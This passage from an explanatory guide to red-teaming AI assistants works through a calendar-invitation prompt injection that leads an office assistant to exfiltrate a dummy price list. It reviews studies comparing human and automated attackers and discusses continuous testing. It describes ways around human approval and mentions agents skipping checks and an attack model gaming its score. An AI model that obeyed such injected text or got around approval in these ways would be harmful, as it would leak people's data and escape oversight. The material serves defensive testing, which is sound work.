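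Stolen data can also leave through the calendar. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Miggo found in Gemini, which has since been mitigated. The attacker's instructions were in the description field of a calendar invitation. According to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, Gemini put the private details into a new calendar event and added the attacker to it. If the office assistant can do the same, requiring approval only for outgoing emails would not prevent this kind of theft.

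Much of this step is conventional penetration testing, because it concerns the software around the model. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that PyRIT doesn't check whether that software enforces its rules. OWASP AI Exchange recommends bypassing the model and sending handmade tool calls to the layer that controls access. The tester uses the test employee's credentials to send a call requesting an email to an outside address, and the mail service accepts it. The only rule against such messages is a sentence in the developer's instructions, which an injection can override.

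She then checks four other areas, most of them also on OWASP AI Exchange's list:

| Area | What she checks | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the document search drops files that the company has deleted or restricted | An old price list could still leak after the company removes the original |
| Connectors, which link the assistant to mail, calendar and files | Whether they have known flaws or accept ordinary web attacks | An attacker might read calendars without sending an invitation |
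| Web interface | Whether links or code from a retrieved document run in the employee's browser | Opening the briefing could itself send data out |
| Logs | Whether they record every tool call, and whether the assistant can alter them | The company may need to find out if somebody has already used the attack |

Connectors deserve particular attention. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in 2025 in software related to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The connection between a user and a chatbot can also leak information in ways that testing with hostile prompts would not reveal. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack that used token lengths to reconstruct encrypted responses from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot.

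### Joining weaknesses together

In the Microsoft operation that began with leaked function names, testers combined reconnaissance, indirect injection and code execution to reach private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the testers wrote the injections by hand. Each stage depended on the one before, so a tool that scored the stages separately might have rated the first as a trivial leak and never attempted the others.

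Leaked details of this kind seem to be useful quite often. Microsoft reports that many of its most damaging attack chains over a year of testing agents depended on details of the system's design or capabilities, which testers often got simply by asking. The office assistant's testers therefore have a reason to return to their lowest-ranked lead, the 70 successes in which the assistant recited its instructions. Those instructions include the rule about looking up documents before a meeting, which would tell an attacker how to phrase the invitation. An outsider can't use the chat window, but an employee could pass the rule on or an injection might extract it, so the lead probably deserves a harm score higher than 1.

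The testers should also try to defeat the likely repair, which is to have an employee approve each message to an outside address. Microsoft's testers exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. They wore people down with repeated requests, got agents to skip checks that did not run every time, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several cases, a single outside input led to stolen data or access to other systems, with no human involvement after someone started the agent. Microsoft doesn't give numbers for these frequencies, so it isn't clear how many attempts failed.

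In a trial version of the approval screen, the assistant writes its own description of the message. An employee who sees a note about sending a briefing to a meeting guest could easily approve the message. Microsoft recommends writing the description from the underlying tool call, which here would reveal the recipient and the attached price list. It also recommends running the approval step every time, rather than leaving the model to decide whether to run it.

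### Proving the harm with dummy data

Everything so far has happened on a test copy. With the company's written permission, the testers now try the attack on the live system, using a test employee's account and an outside mailbox that they control. As in the automated tests, they plant a dummy price list with invented product codes. They stop once one of those codes reaches the outside mailbox. Using the real price list would not prove anything more, and it would put confidential prices in the mailbox and the test logs.

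The dummy has to be a fair substitute for the real list, so the testers give it the same access rights and put it in the same folder. If it were the only document that mentioned prices, or if everyone in the company could open it, the test would exaggerate the danger. OWASP AI Exchange advises adding test material through the system's normal route and checking that the search finds it before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, testers could mistake a failed search for resistance to the attack.

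The attack works on the sixth try against the live system. The testers then delete the invitation, the dummy file and the sent message, and check whether the assistant saved anything from the invitation. Microsoft warns that one successful injection can affect later sessions if an agent has a lasting memory, so a careless penetration test could leave a real weakness behind.

### Measuring how often it works

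The testers now know that the exploit works, but one success in six tries gives a poor estimate of its success rate. They return the short version to the tool and run it on the test copy. The tool writes 50 variants of the invitation and tries each in four conditions, for a total of 200 runs. The scorer checks outgoing emails and new calendar events for the dummy product codes, so the testers have few unclear results to review. The attack succeeds in 30 runs, or 15%.

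A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.15, n is the number of runs, 200, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 11% to 21%. A simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives nearly the same answer here, but it fails when an attack succeeds in none of the runs, because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval for no successes in 50 runs is 0% to 7%.

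The overall rate hides large differences between the conditions:

| Employee's request | Instructions in the title | Instructions in the description |
|---|---|---|
| What is on today? | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Prepare me for my next meeting | 5 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

This supports the tester's hypothesis better than her ten tries did. It also shows that 15% is an average over a mix of tests the testers chose. If they had tested only briefings with the instructions in the description, they would have reported 42%, with an interval of about 29% to 56%. The company should see both numbers, along with an estimate of how often employees ask for briefings.

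A 15% success rate would be too low for OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a programme for outside researchers, which accepts this kind of attack only if it can be reproduced at least half the time. That threshold makes sense for a company that has to check reports from strangers, but it would be a bad reason for the office assistant's owner to ignore the exploit. If an attacker invites ten employees who can open the price list, and each invitation independently has a 15% chance of working, the chance of at least one leak is about 80%.

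### What the finding should record

OWASP AI Exchange asks for reproduction steps and an observed rate instead of a single pass or fail. An engineer who has to repair the assistant needs more than that:

| Item | Entry for the calendar exploit |
|---|---|
| Attack path | An outsider sends an invitation, an employee asks for a briefing, and the assistant emails the price list to the outsider |
| Weaknesses | The model follows instructions in the invitation, the calendar accepts invitations from strangers, and the mail service doesn't restrict recipients |
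| System tested | Versions of the model and instructions, connected tools, permissions and dates |
| Steps to reproduce | The shortest working invitation, the employee's request and the settings, kept under restricted access |
| Success rate | 30 of 200 runs overall, with the results for each condition |
| Reach | Any document the invited employee can open |
| Evidence | The log of tool calls, and the dummy price list in the testers' outside mailbox |
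| Detection | The logs recorded the message, but nobody received an alert |
| Not tested | Attachments, other languages and the phone app |
| Suggested repair | An employee approves the exact recipient and content of anything going outside the company |

The weaknesses have separate entries because different people may have to fix them. The calendar's administrator can block invitations from strangers the same day, while changing the approval process might take a month. The team can also keep the exploit as a regression test for both fixes.

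### From a tester's idea to automated variants

Testers can also supply ideas for tools to develop. During her unguided hours, a tester might happen to see the assistant treat a colleague's calendar note as an instruction, but only once. To turn this into a seed, an example from which a tool makes variants, she describes the technique in a sentence, specifies what must stay the same and what may change, and supplies a scorer. Here, the instruction must stay inside a calendar entry, but the tool can change its position in the entry, its language, the employee's request and the route by which data leaves.

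Four positions, five languages, four requests and three routes make 240 combinations. Running each five times makes 1,200 runs, which would take a tester 100 hours at five minutes each. The tool can finish them overnight, but five runs are too few to judge a single combination. The testers should instead compare results by language, with 240 runs for each, or by position, with 300 runs for each.

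PyRIT began in 2022 as one-off scripts used by Microsoft's red team, which added features it found useful as it tested more systems (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a newer framework for turning red-team findings into repeatable tests of agents. In IT Brew's *RAMPART and Clarity*, Microsoft's Siva Kumar says RAMPART builds on PyRIT and lets testers vary their simulated attacks.

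Variants have the same limits as the seed they came from. Rawat and colleagues point out that the attacks a tool generates depend on its seed data, on how its users prompt the models inside it, and on the target it practises against. If every seed is a calendar entry, a team will learn nothing about comments in shared documents from 1,200 runs. The team can reduce this problem by collecting seeds from several people, preferably including an employee who uses the assistant every day and knows what she would accept without question.

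PI-Hunter provides some evidence that specific seeds work better than broad ones. Seeded with broad requests, it found 19% of the poisoned sources, and 23% of the sources it named were poisoned. With a separate request for each source, those figures rose to 48% and 78%. But a model wrote both sets of seeds, so the experiment shows that it helps to know which sources an agent reads, but doesn't show that a person has to supply that knowledge.

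### Dividing the work

Tools are suited to work that is easy to specify and tedious to repeat, such as replaying an attack, deleting its elements in every combination or translating it into five languages. People are more useful when the answer depends on the company. A tester can ask the sales director how damaging a leaked price list would be, or learn that employees request briefings every morning. She can also judge intent, since the same tool call that emails a document to an outside guest may be what the employee wanted one day and theft the next. It is also people who have put together unfamiliar combinations, such as a leaked rule, a calendar with too few checks on what it accepts and an unrestricted mail service. Experiments measuring the advantages of tools and people have had more mixed results than this division suggests.

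The division of work between tool and tester also changes as models improve. PI-Hunter now maps an agent's data sources and plans where to look, which a tester would once have done by hand. AutoRISE's coding agent rewrites its own attack methods. The chain that Bullwinkel and colleagues described in January 2025 needed handwritten injections, but it may no longer need them. A team can check by occasionally giving the tool a lead that a tester has already turned into an exploit, without the tester's notes, and counting how many of the seven steps the tool completes.

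Some decisions should stay with people even if a model could make them well. Sending a hostile invitation into a live system may disrupt somebody's work or expose real data, and the tester who authorises it has to answer to the client. An agent can prepare and propose the test, but it shouldn't have the credentials to run it without the tester's approval.

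## What experiments show about people, automation and the two together

Testers with good tools ought to do better than testers or tools alone. An experiment could check this by giving similar testers the same target and randomly assigning them to work by hand, only run the tool, or do both. The largest published comparison instead uses records of people who chose their own methods. Smaller studies had more control, but they compared a crowd with an algorithm, professionals with AI agents, or students with and without suggestions.

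### Self-chosen methods on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. A typical challenge is to extract a secret that the model's instructions tell it to protect. Users can type attacks into a chat window or send them from a program, for which the site supplies sample code. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

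Just under 2% of attempts succeeded. The researchers mostly counted whether a user eventually solved a challenge, with each user's work on one challenge as one case:

| How the user worked on the challenge | Solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| With any automation (347 cases) | 69.5% |
| Automation only (160 of the 347) | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual sessions (187 of the 347) | 63.1% |

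The people who automated did not pick easier challenges. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by the number of people who automated it gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. The difference is more likely to come from the users' skill and effort. Somebody who writes an attack program for a practice website is probably more skilled and determined than the typical visitor, who made 18 attempts in total. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Automation makes it easy to try hundreds of times, so some of the advantage surely comes from automation itself, but these data can't separate the benefit of the program from the persistence of the person who ran it.

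The labels add to the problem because they depend partly on persistence. The researchers had to infer who was using a program. Their first rules counted any session of ten or fewer requests as manual and any session of more than 1,000 as automated, so a visitor who typed six prompts and left was counted as a failed manual attempt. For the rest, they used a trained classifier and then two language models, which often disagreed. Claude 3.7 classed 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o classed 881. A session was supposed to count as automated if either model classed it that way, yet the final total is 868, fewer than GPT-4o's count alone. Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, and they give no overall error rate.

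Their timing results are even harder to use. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. That makes the manual users 7.7 times faster, but the paper's figure is 5.2. The text also describes manual solutions to a challenge called popcorn that took 167 minutes, but the results table shows that nobody solved it by hand. Timing started at a user's first attempt, so it left out any time spent writing the program beforehand. And people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so the manual times come disproportionately from easy challenges.

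All the authors worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells the automated testing agent that attacked Llama Scout, so an independent repeat would be useful. It should preferably use newer targets, because most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were already old when data collection ended in March 2025.

### Why the mixed group proves so little

Mulla and colleagues sensibly advise testers to think up promising attacks by hand and then automate the search for variations, much as the office assistant's testers did with the calendar exploit. The Crucible figures don't support this advice, because users who mixed the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated.

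The figures don't refute the advice either, because users often had a reason to switch. Suppose 1,000 people start a challenge by hand. 480 solve it and are counted as manual successes. Of the 520 who fail, 100 write a program, and 63 of them succeed. The mixed group's success rate is therefore 63%, but everyone in it had already failed by hand. If all 520 had written programs and done equally well, about 808 of the original 1,000 would have solved the challenge, or 81%, which is better than automation alone achieved on Crucible. In this invented case, starting by hand and automating after a failure is the best of the three strategies, even though the mixed group looks worse than the automated one.

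Some of the real mixed users may instead have run a program first, failed, and gone back to typing. Crucible recorded the time of every attempt, so the researchers could have reported how many mixed users had failed by hand before running a program. They could also have compared people who switched with people who kept typing for equally long.

"Mixed" also describes the recommended method only loosely, because a user who types fifty unrelated prompts and then runs the sample code has used both methods without letting one guide the other. The automation-only group had human help too, since somebody had to write or adapt each program, perhaps using an idea from an earlier challenge.

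Two of the paper's examples suggest that people and programs succeed in different ways. One automated session attacked a chatbot connected to a database and got the protected contents on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes to the request. A person would probably have given up long before that. On another challenge, a person working by hand got the secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle. However, the researchers picked these examples, and a language model can also write riddles easily.

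### A crowd against one search

People did better than automation in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got above 90% for most of them. Against Meta-SecAlign, for example, their automated search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo.

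The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text to hide in data that an AI agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The researchers could compare the contestants with the automated search on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. The search rewrote earlier attacks using a second model's comments and scores. It ran once per scenario, with up to 800 attempts.

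| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search, one run per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried every scenario | Below 69% |

The 100% means that at least one person broke each scenario. Adding people raises this figure just as repeating an attack does. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them would break it, although a typical contestant would almost always fail. The 100% is therefore a poor guide for a company choosing between two testers and a tool.

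The individual results are more relevant to that company. The best person broke about 22 scenarios, while the search broke 20. All three people had chosen to attempt every scenario, so they were probably among the keenest contestants. They didn't spend equal effort on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues say the comparison would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts.

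The search would probably have done better with several chances too. Its results varied a lot from run to run, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. The researchers expect independent restarts to help considerably. A team with a budget of 800 attempts might do better with several short searches than one long one, though the study didn't test this.

Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare people with tools, because they reflect the contest's rules as well as the difficulty of the target. Contestants attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with 9.3% of submissions when the agent had no added defence, but with 23.8% when a filter called PromptGuard checked the input. The filter probably did not make the agent so much weaker. The contest gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, so people had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that already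 worked, and different people may have attempted the two versions of the agent.

Nasr and colleagues believe that expert attackers still routinely beat automated ones, and cite several earlier contests. One was a large public competition on attacking AI agents, which Andy Zou of the security company Gray Swan and colleagues described in 2025. Such contests are good evidence that a defence can be broken, but weaker evidence about how one tester compares with one tool, because many people attack the same target.

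The automated attacks in this study also needed a lot of human help. The researchers chose which kind of attack to use on each defence, designed ways to score progress, and checked every reported success by hand. One attacking model had learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so its score was not useful evidence about the defence.

Human knowledge helped most clearly against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the data as containing an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. When the researchers gave the search MELON's paper and code, it soon found attacks that stayed inactive during the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%. The testers of the office assistant could similarly give their tool a description of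 how the approval screen works before running another night of attacks.

### Professionals against AI agents

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared individual professionals with individual AI agents. The Stanford-led team paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours testing a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave the same task to existing AI agents and to two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent system they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate step checks submissions for duplicates and false positives.

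The targets were ordinary computers and servers, not AI systems. The results are therefore more relevant to testing the later parts of an attack path, such as the office assistant's mail service and connectors, than to finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

The score for each participant was:

total score = sum of (technical complexity + severity weight) over all valid vulnerabilities

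The severity weight ran from 1 for an informational weakness to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity combined the difficulty of finding a flaw with the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who only verified that a flaw was present lost a fifth of the exploit difficulty instead of gaining all of it. These are some of the results:

| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
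| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The scoring system rewards difficult exploits more than a client might, but this version also ranked second on severity alone, behind a different professional from the one who beat it overall. GPT-5 beat five of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS but only two when it ran in Codex. The software around a model can therefore matter a great deal, and a comparison of "AI" with people is a comparison with the particular agent tested.

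Only 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one false positive, ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server had returned a success code. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed.

The professionals and the agents had complementary strengths. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS missed this route because it struggled with graphical interfaces. On an old server, the encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and broke in.

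Together, the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, but none of them found more than 13. Most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people. A second tester with different habits may therefore find more new vulnerabilities than the first would by working longer, and the same is probably true of a tool that works differently from both.

ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. The better version cost $59, almost as much as the professional. The ARTEMIS figures don't include the researcher who watched each agent throughout the test or the university employee who monitored the network. A company might need less supervision, but an unsupervised agent could damage a live system and cost more than the company saved on wages.

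The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for proper statistical tests. The professionals had far less time than the one or two weeks of a typical penetration test, and the university's defenders knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Four of the researchers worked at Gray Swan, and the project received a gift from OpenAI, which supplied some of the models. All the models dated from 2025, so the ranking of people and agents may well have changed.

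The most relevant result for directing tools came from a smaller trial, in which Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. The hints had five levels of detail. With the most detailed hints, it found three of the four vulnerabilities. It found two at each of the next two levels, none at the fourth, and one at the fifth, where it was told only which machine to examine. Because it found each vulnerability at least once, the researchers concluded that its main difficulty was recognising what to look for, not carrying out the attack.

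The trial ran each combination only once, for at most two hours, so small differences between levels mean little. Even the vaguest hint also narrowed the search from 8,000 machines to one. Still, the trial supports giving a tool a tester's partly developed idea. For the office assistant, a tester who suspects a flaw in the document search should probably name the component and the suspected weakness instead of asking the agent to examine everything.

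### Guided and unguided testers

Automated results might also help testers decide where to look. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT has helped Microsoft's red team find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more kinds of risk. They were in a good position to notice, but they don't compare testers with and without it. In the Stanford study, the two highest-scoring professionals combined automated scans with careful manual analysis, while weaker ones relied too much on unchecked tool output. Relying on tools may have made people perform worse, or weaker testers may just have been less able to check the output.

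A brief search of research preprints found no controlled test in which some testers saw the ranked results of an earlier automated scan and others did not. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, but gave testers suggested attacks instead of scan results. They asked 71 university students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first.

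The help came from three AI agents. One suggested attacks, another read each finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and the third drafted a report. These were the results:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
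| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The improvement in the success rate was large and unlikely to be due to chance, but it was uneven. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes either way. With help, students tried a wider range of strategies and products but did not clearly cover more types of failure. As a group, they had already tried every strategy on the researchers' list without help, so the suggestions mainly spread known ideas to more people. That is valuable for a beginner but may do less for an experienced tester.

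Some of the benefit carried over to the attacks students wrote themselves, which succeeded 12.9% of the time during the assisted period and 4.4% during the unassisted period. The suggested attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time. The students may have learned from the suggestions, although those who kept writing their own attacks when help was available may also have been the more confident students.

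Six students said the suggestions anchored their thinking. One noticed that after using a few AI suggestions, their own attacks began to follow the same style. This is modest support for letting the office assistant's testers explore before they see the scan results. Students found the suggestions most useful when they had no direction of their own, so one compromise might be for testers to begin unguided and ask for suggestions when they run out of ideas.

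The agent that flagged failures had a more worrying effect. It flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, but the study counted only 51 as successful. Students recorded the same type of failure as the agent on 264 of the flagged attempts, so at least 213 of these agreements were on attempts that the study did not count as successes. The students and the researchers may have applied different standards, but agreeing with the agent was also less work. Students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

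This fits Zhang and colleagues' concern that relying too much on automation reduces testers' agency. It also matters when testers check a scorer by hand. They should label a sample of responses before seeing the scorer's verdicts, because otherwise their agreement may not be independent evidence that the verdicts were right.

The experiment leaves the main question open. Park and colleagues gave students all three kinds of help together, so the improvement can't be credited to the suggestions alone. A lead also tells the tester that something similar has already worked on this system, which a suggested attack does not. That should make a lead more useful, but it might also make testers less willing to look elsewhere. Finally, the students spent twelve minutes looking for bad shopping advice, which is very different from spending a week turning a weakness into a working exploit.

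How a team words a lead could also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested how instructions affect an AI attacker. They took instructions from five real exercises, including one run by Gray Swan, and rewrote them for three types of harm at three levels of detail. The attacker used the resulting 45 sets of instructions to produce 22,500 attacks on five models.

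Naming either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than naming something in between. Attacks also tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The researchers deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions were already part of the five original sets of instructions. With only five sets, it is hard to tell whether the examples helped or whether the instructions that had them were better in some other way.

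The attackers were also language models, so people may respond differently. A team could still try the idea with little effort by giving a tester either a general goal, such as getting confidential data out of the company, or a precise lead with an example. A hint in between, such as "Look for calendar problems", may narrow her search without giving her much to work with.

### What a direct test would take

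An experimenter could test whether automated results help testers by having each tester attack two similar systems, one with checked and grouped leads and one without. Half the testers would get the leads on their first system and the other half on their second. The recorded hours should include time spent reading the scan results, because otherwise the comparison would leave out part of the work of using the leads. Someone who doesn't know whether the tester had leads should reproduce each finding and judge its harm.

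Such a test would need more testers than most companies employ. Suppose that an unguided tester produces two findings a week on average and a guided one produces three. If the researchers use separate groups, the approximate number needed in each group is:

testers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance without leads + variance with leads) ÷ (difference in averages)²

The first two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the number of findings varies about as much as expected by chance alone, each variance equals its average. The formula then gives 7.84 × (2 + 3) ÷ 1², or about 40 testers in each group. Differences in skill would raise the number needed, while having every tester work both with and without leads would lower it.

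Counting findings could also hide the effect of anchoring. A guided tester might prove three attacks related to the leads and miss a more serious one that the tool never tried. The experimenter could check for this by planting one weakness that the automated scan can detect and another that it can't, such as a summary that leaves out an important contract clause. If guided testers found the first more often than unguided testers and the second less often, a team would know to withhold the scan results from some testers for part of the week.

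## One-off assessments and continuous testing

A point-in-time test assesses one version of a system during a fixed period. Continuous testing repeats tests on a schedule or after each change for as long as the system is in use. The two testers' assessment of the office assistant is a point-in-time test. They finish on a Friday, and the following Tuesday a developer connects the assistant to the company's chat service so that it can post messages for employees. This gives an attacker a new place to hide instructions and a new way to get data out, and the testers' report covers neither.

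It would be easy to conclude that companies should simply test continuously, but the two methods answer different questions:

| | Point-in-time assessment | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What could a capable attacker do to this version? | Has the system become easier to attack since the last run? |
| Version covered | One, preferably frozen during the test | Each version that a schedule or trigger catches |
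| Depth | Testers can follow a path through several weaknesses to a proven harm | Mostly known attacks and variants of them |
| Evidence produced | Findings with steps to reproduce them | A dated series of success rates |
| Cost | High for each assessment, with little in between | Setup, computing and a steady supply of results to read |
| Use of people | Testers explore the system and build exploits | Testers investigate alerts and add new attacks |

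Continuous testing can take more staff time than expected. If the overnight scan of the office assistant ran five nights a week and flagged 128 attempts each time, reading them at two minutes each would take about 21 hours a week, more than half of one tester's time. A team therefore needs rules for deciding which results a person reads.

One-off assessments are limited because testing often stops when the testers leave. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, points out that a red team may find serious weaknesses in one version but not apply the same attacks consistently to later ones.

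### Changes that put a result out of date

At least seven kinds of change can make an old test result misleading:

| What changes | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model with one that obeys calendar invitations more readily |
| System prompt | A developer tells the assistant to look up documents before every meeting |
| Tools | The assistant can now post to the chat service |
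| Permissions | The assistant can now share folders with outside guests |
| Documents | A manager moves the payroll file to a folder that everyone can open |
| Filters | The mail filter's supplier relaxes a rule that used to quarantine hostile emails |
| Published attacks | A researcher describes a new way to disguise an injection |

The company's developers control only some of these. A manager who moves a file doesn't think of it as changing the AI system, and a newly published attack doesn't change the system at all. A team that tests only when developers release new code would miss both.

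An upgrade can also make a system easier to attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to hijack. A small change to the system prompt can matter too, as it did for Microsoft's email assistant.

### How long a version goes untested

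A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how quickly one-off results go out of date. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of r a day, and a team tests every T days. The chance that nothing has changed t days after a test is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the T days between tests gives the share of time that the company runs a tested version. The rest is:

untested share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

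With one change a week, the results are:

| Time between tests | Share of time on an untested version |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 92% |
| A month | 77% |
| A week | 37% |
| A day | 7% |

The formula treats each test as instantaneous, so it overstates the value of long assessments. If testers spend two weeks on the assistant and a third week writing their report, there is only a 5% chance that the live system is unchanged when the report arrives. They can work on a frozen copy to keep their results consistent, but the live system will keep changing.

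Testing before each release helps more than a tighter schedule alone. If the team tests three quarters of the changes before they go live, a weekly scan has to catch only the remaining quarter, and the untested share falls from 37% to at most 12%.

An untested system is not necessarily vulnerable. The model gives the same weight to a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt as to a new mail tool. If only one change in ten could affect an attack path, the quarterly figure falls from 92% to 44%. Developers also tend to make changes in batches, which lowers the figure further.

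The 7% for daily tests can mislead in the other direction, because the formula measures only how recent the tests are. If a scan sent the same 200 hostile emails every night, nearly every version would count as tested, even though the scan never tried a calendar invitation. The scan also couldn't trace the calendar exploit through the document search and the unrestricted mail service, as the testers did.

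### Triggers and the regression set

A continuous programme usually starts with a regression set, a collection of known attacks that the team reruns to check whether its fixes still hold. The team should add two tests based on the calendar exploit, because the company has two things to check.

The first test sends the mail service a handmade tool call with an outside address that no employee has approved. The service should refuse it every time, so one accepted call is a failure. The second sends the hostile invitation and measures how often the model obeys it. The company can't expect this rate to be zero for every wording. Because the tests are separate, an engineer can tell whether the mail rule has broken or the model has become more likely to obey a hostile invitation.

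The invitation succeeded in 42% of tries when the employee asked for a briefing and the instructions were in the description. The team can use this condition to check a new version quickly with six tries. If the new version had completely undone the fix, the invitation would fail in all six tries only about 4% of the time. Detecting a partial return of the weakness would take many more tries.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new deployment pass the full regression set before release. That is a good rule for the mail service, but it would be unworkable for attacks on the model if passing meant that no attack succeeded. If the set had 200 attacks and each independently succeeded 1% of the time, only 13% of runs would pass, even if nothing had changed. Developers would soon rerun the tests until they passed, or delete the troublesome ones. It is better to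 set a maximum success rate for each group of attacks.

The amount of testing should depend on what happened:

| Trigger | What the team runs |
|---|---|
| Any release | The regression set, plus ordinary tasks to check that the assistant still works |
| A new model | The same, plus several hours of fresh automated attacks |
| A new tool or permission | The same as for a release, after a tester adds the new attack paths to the coverage map |
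| A newly published attack | A tester's attempt to reproduce it, followed by automated variants |
| A real incident | A replay of the attack, which then joins the regression set |
| Every night | A sample of the regression set, and a check of who can open sensitive files |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security research, supports several of these triggers. It recommends running automated adversarial tests when tools, prompts or policies change, and using incident reviews to produce attack replays that can block a later release.

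The ordinary tasks matter because a filter could get a perfect security score by blocking every calendar invitation, including legitimate ones. OWASP AI Exchange calls testing with such tasks positive testing. It also advises sending attacks through the filters used in production and setting aside attacks whose risk the company has accepted. For example, if role-play prompts make the assistant recite its instructions, a team might set those prompts aside until the instructions contain sensitive information.

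A broken testing tool can make a system look safe. If the tool's login expires, for example, every attack fails and the dashboard shows no successful attacks. A team can guard against this by keeping an old, vulnerable copy of the assistant and sending it a few attacks that work on it each night. If those attacks stop working, the team should repair the tool before trusting its other results.

### Telling a worse version from bad luck

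Suppose a group of attacks succeeded twice in 100 runs last week and eight times in 100 runs after a release. The rate appears to have quadrupled. To test whether chance could explain the rise, the team can calculate:

z = (new rate − old rate) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the success rate for both sets of runs combined, 5%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. z is about 1.95, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96. With so few successes the formula is only approximate. An exact calculation gives a 10% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true success rate had not changed. If the same rates came from 300 runs each, with 6 successes and then 24, z would be about 3.4, which would be very unlikely without a real change.

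Tracking more groups of attacks produces more false alarms. If the team tracks 40 groups and raises an alert whenever z exceeds 1.96, it should expect about one false alarm every night. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces this to about one every two and a half weeks, but the rise from 2 to 8 in 100 would then not trigger an alert.

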